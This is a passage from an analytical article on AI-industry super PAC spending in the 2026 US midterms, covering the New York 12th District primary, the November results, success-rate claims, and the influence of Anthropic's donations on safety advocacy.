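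The restriction also matters less than it seems. Suppose a group has $20 million but wants to spend that much on education and the same amount on elections. If a donor gives it $20 million for education alone, it can spend all of its original money on elections. The donor has kept its promise but has indirectly paid for campaign advertisements. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That money could have come entirely from other donors.

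Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also donated $1 million of his own money to Public First's bipartisan super PAC. Amodei and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures reported in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). The company has a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which accepts up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives to candidates of both parties.

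### The race in New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in a district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the election. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had wanted a stricter law than the one the governor signed. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

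Most sources put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at a little over $8 million, but their totals for both sides vary much more.

| Count | Both sides together | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | more than $15 million | Made before the primary, when spending was unfinished |
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |
| Stan | about $23 million | The same two networks, with about $15 million for Public First |
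| Rogelberg | $27 million | Adds other safety super PACs, for $19 million in support of Bores |
| Bloomberg, as InternetUA reported it | more than $29 million | A count from July, perhaps with later filings |

Subtracting Leading the Future's $8 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, slightly less than Stan's figure. Larsen's super PAC, which had spent nearly $2 million on Bores shortly before the primary, accounts for part of the remaining gap. By any of the later counts, the safety side spent at least one and a half times as much as Leading the Future, but Bores, the candidate it backed, came second. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote.

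Bores's advantage was smaller than these figures suggest, because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's spending on attacks, that brought the money against Bores to about $18 million, almost as much as the $19 million supporting him. Lasher was also the expected winner.

Leading the Future gained little in policy from Bores's defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on new data centres. He told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

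Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin is an ally of Bores on this issue, and his evidence is weak because candidates usually become better known as a campaign goes on, and super PACs spent at least $13 million promoting Bores. When asked about the result, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future did not celebrate, and said his group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

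The race may have mattered more for what other politicians learned from it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send signals. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help. A legislator could draw either lesson from Bores's campaign. Opponents spent $8 million on advertising against Bores and supporters spent more than that defending him, but he won't be in Congress.

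### What happened in November

Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED figures that Stan cites. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Its largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs supported Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The table shows this race and others in which AI groups spent money. Its figures are White's, except where it gives a range.

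| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
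| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the table supports a more modest conclusion, because one of the Republicans that Public First had backed also lost. White found that the combined AI and crypto side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million behind the losing campaigns. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

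### A success rate of 92 percent

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026) tested this claim in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* by separating competitive races from the rest. In *Election results*, she counts a race as competitive if independent forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning towards one party.

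Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and ten of the 18 competitive races. Overall they won 84 of 92, or 91 percent, which is close to the spokesman's figure, but they won only 56 percent of the competitive races.

A donor with no influence could have done almost as well as Fairshake. If he had backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races, he would have expected to pick 83 winners out of 92, or 90 percent. Fairshake picked 84. Its record looks worse when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went on candidates who lost.

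The same caution applies to AI groups. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and one had lost. Every candidate Public First Action supported had won except Bores, according to CNBC. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

White's method excludes the easy wins, but it can't measure how the money affected the remaining races. If $5 million in advertisements raises a candidate's share of the vote from 44 to 47 percent, the advertisements worked even though the candidate lost. A network that backs only candidates who are slightly ahead will look effective even if its advertisements do nothing.

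Spending may also affect primaries more than general elections. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that (64 percent) backed winners. Primary voters choose among candidates of the same party and often know little about them, so an advertisement is more likely to change their minds. But Juliana Stratton won the Illinois Senate primary even though Fairshake spent $10 million against her, and she won in November too.

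### Why the industry's candidates lost

A national swing toward the Democrats, who won control of Congress, explains much of the result, since most of the candidates AI groups supported in close races were Republicans. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, as one would expect if voters were punishing the party and paying little attention to its AI donors. A better test would compare these Republicans with others who ran in similar districts without AI money, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

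Voters were also angry about data centres and jobs. On the same day, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, a result too lopsided for the party swing to explain. The measures probably appeared where opponents had already organised, so they don't represent the whole country. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races.

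Democratic campaigns clearly thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but it rightly notes that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. Most of the advertisements linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, so they are weak evidence that voters want audits of frontier models. In a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39.

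Some voters may have objected to the spending itself. One advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her, and she lost. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest figures were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark is telling because OpenAI's president had been one of the largest donors, but it also let Altman distance the company from an embarrassment.

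The industry's account was more positive. In July, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that measure, money spent on safe seats was not wasted, because those winners will vote on AI bills whether or not they needed help. Their votes in 2027 will be a better test of the spending than the election results. Even so, the group made some odd choices in the autumn, such as giving $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

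### Match the money, make it an issue, or stay out

Brad Carson of Public First Action wants to match the industry's money so that "no elected official will stand alone" for supporting AI safeguards. Such a fund resembles insurance, because legislators have less to fear from a $5 million attack if they know someone will answer it. It can also deter attacks without spending anything. But matching becomes expensive when neither side backs down, as happened in New York. Public First's $13 to $15 million there would have paid for about 20 teams of the size that reformers would have needed to match Wall Street's meetings on the Volcker Rule, although donors who like funding elections may not want to pay for work on rule-writing.

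A cheaper approach is to make the opponents' money an issue. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million on nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), one Leading the Future advertisement in Texas praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Winning with such advertisements does not give a candidate a public mandate on AI, whichever side paid for them.

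Guardrails Alliance instead ran advertisements about candidates' positions on AI. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, who said AI was the most important issue of the election, called for a ban on superintelligence and won Michigan's Senate seat. His victory shows that a candidate can take a strong position on AI safety and still win, but it doesn't show that the position helped him, because it was a good year for Democrats.

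This approach could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, and a safety law will need Republican votes in the Senate. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance. Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million of advertising on AI in October, attacked only Republicans. But Guardrails Alliance also targeted some Democrats, and the message can work inside the Republican Party. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his June primary for the state senate.

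Advocates could also stay out of elections and spend their money on lobbying, research and drafting bills. The swing to the Democrats and the anger over data centres would probably have happened without them. Staying out would avoid the accusation that they are buying seats, but it would leave legislators like Bores to face attacks alone, and the next legislator might decide not to sponsor a bill. As a middle course, advocates could promise help only to candidates whom the industry attacks over a safety bill. That would cost less than entering 50 or 60 races, as Carson planned to do, and would be easier to defend in public.

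### Company money on the safety side

Many people see the 2026 race as a contest between two groups of AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that have given more than $180 million to political groups. It argues that such spending gives a few rich donors great power over how their own industry is regulated. White told Michigan Public that the political fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

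Company money could distort what safety groups ask for, even if no one gives an order. A group that depends on an AI company may push for rules the company can easily meet and neglect those that would hurt it, such as a ban on training larger models. Public First Action's priorities include limits on AI chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Company money also makes it easy for opponents to dismiss any safety bill as Anthropic's bill.

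Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that smaller developers should be exempt. In July it asked for rules that go beyond disclosure and would bind Anthropic too, including independent evaluation, civil penalties and eventually a government power to slow or block dangerous models. Supporters can add that refusing Anthropic's money would not have reduced Leading the Future's, and that few other donors could give as much.

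Anthropic is also not the only donor. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google give as well. If Public First Action raised nothing after June except the second gift, Anthropic's share of the total would be about 40 percent. Anthropic does not simply own the group, but a donor with that share can still have a lot of influence. Public First Action could make the suspicion easier to test by publishing its donors' names and any conditions on their gifts, and by saying where it disagrees with Anthropic.
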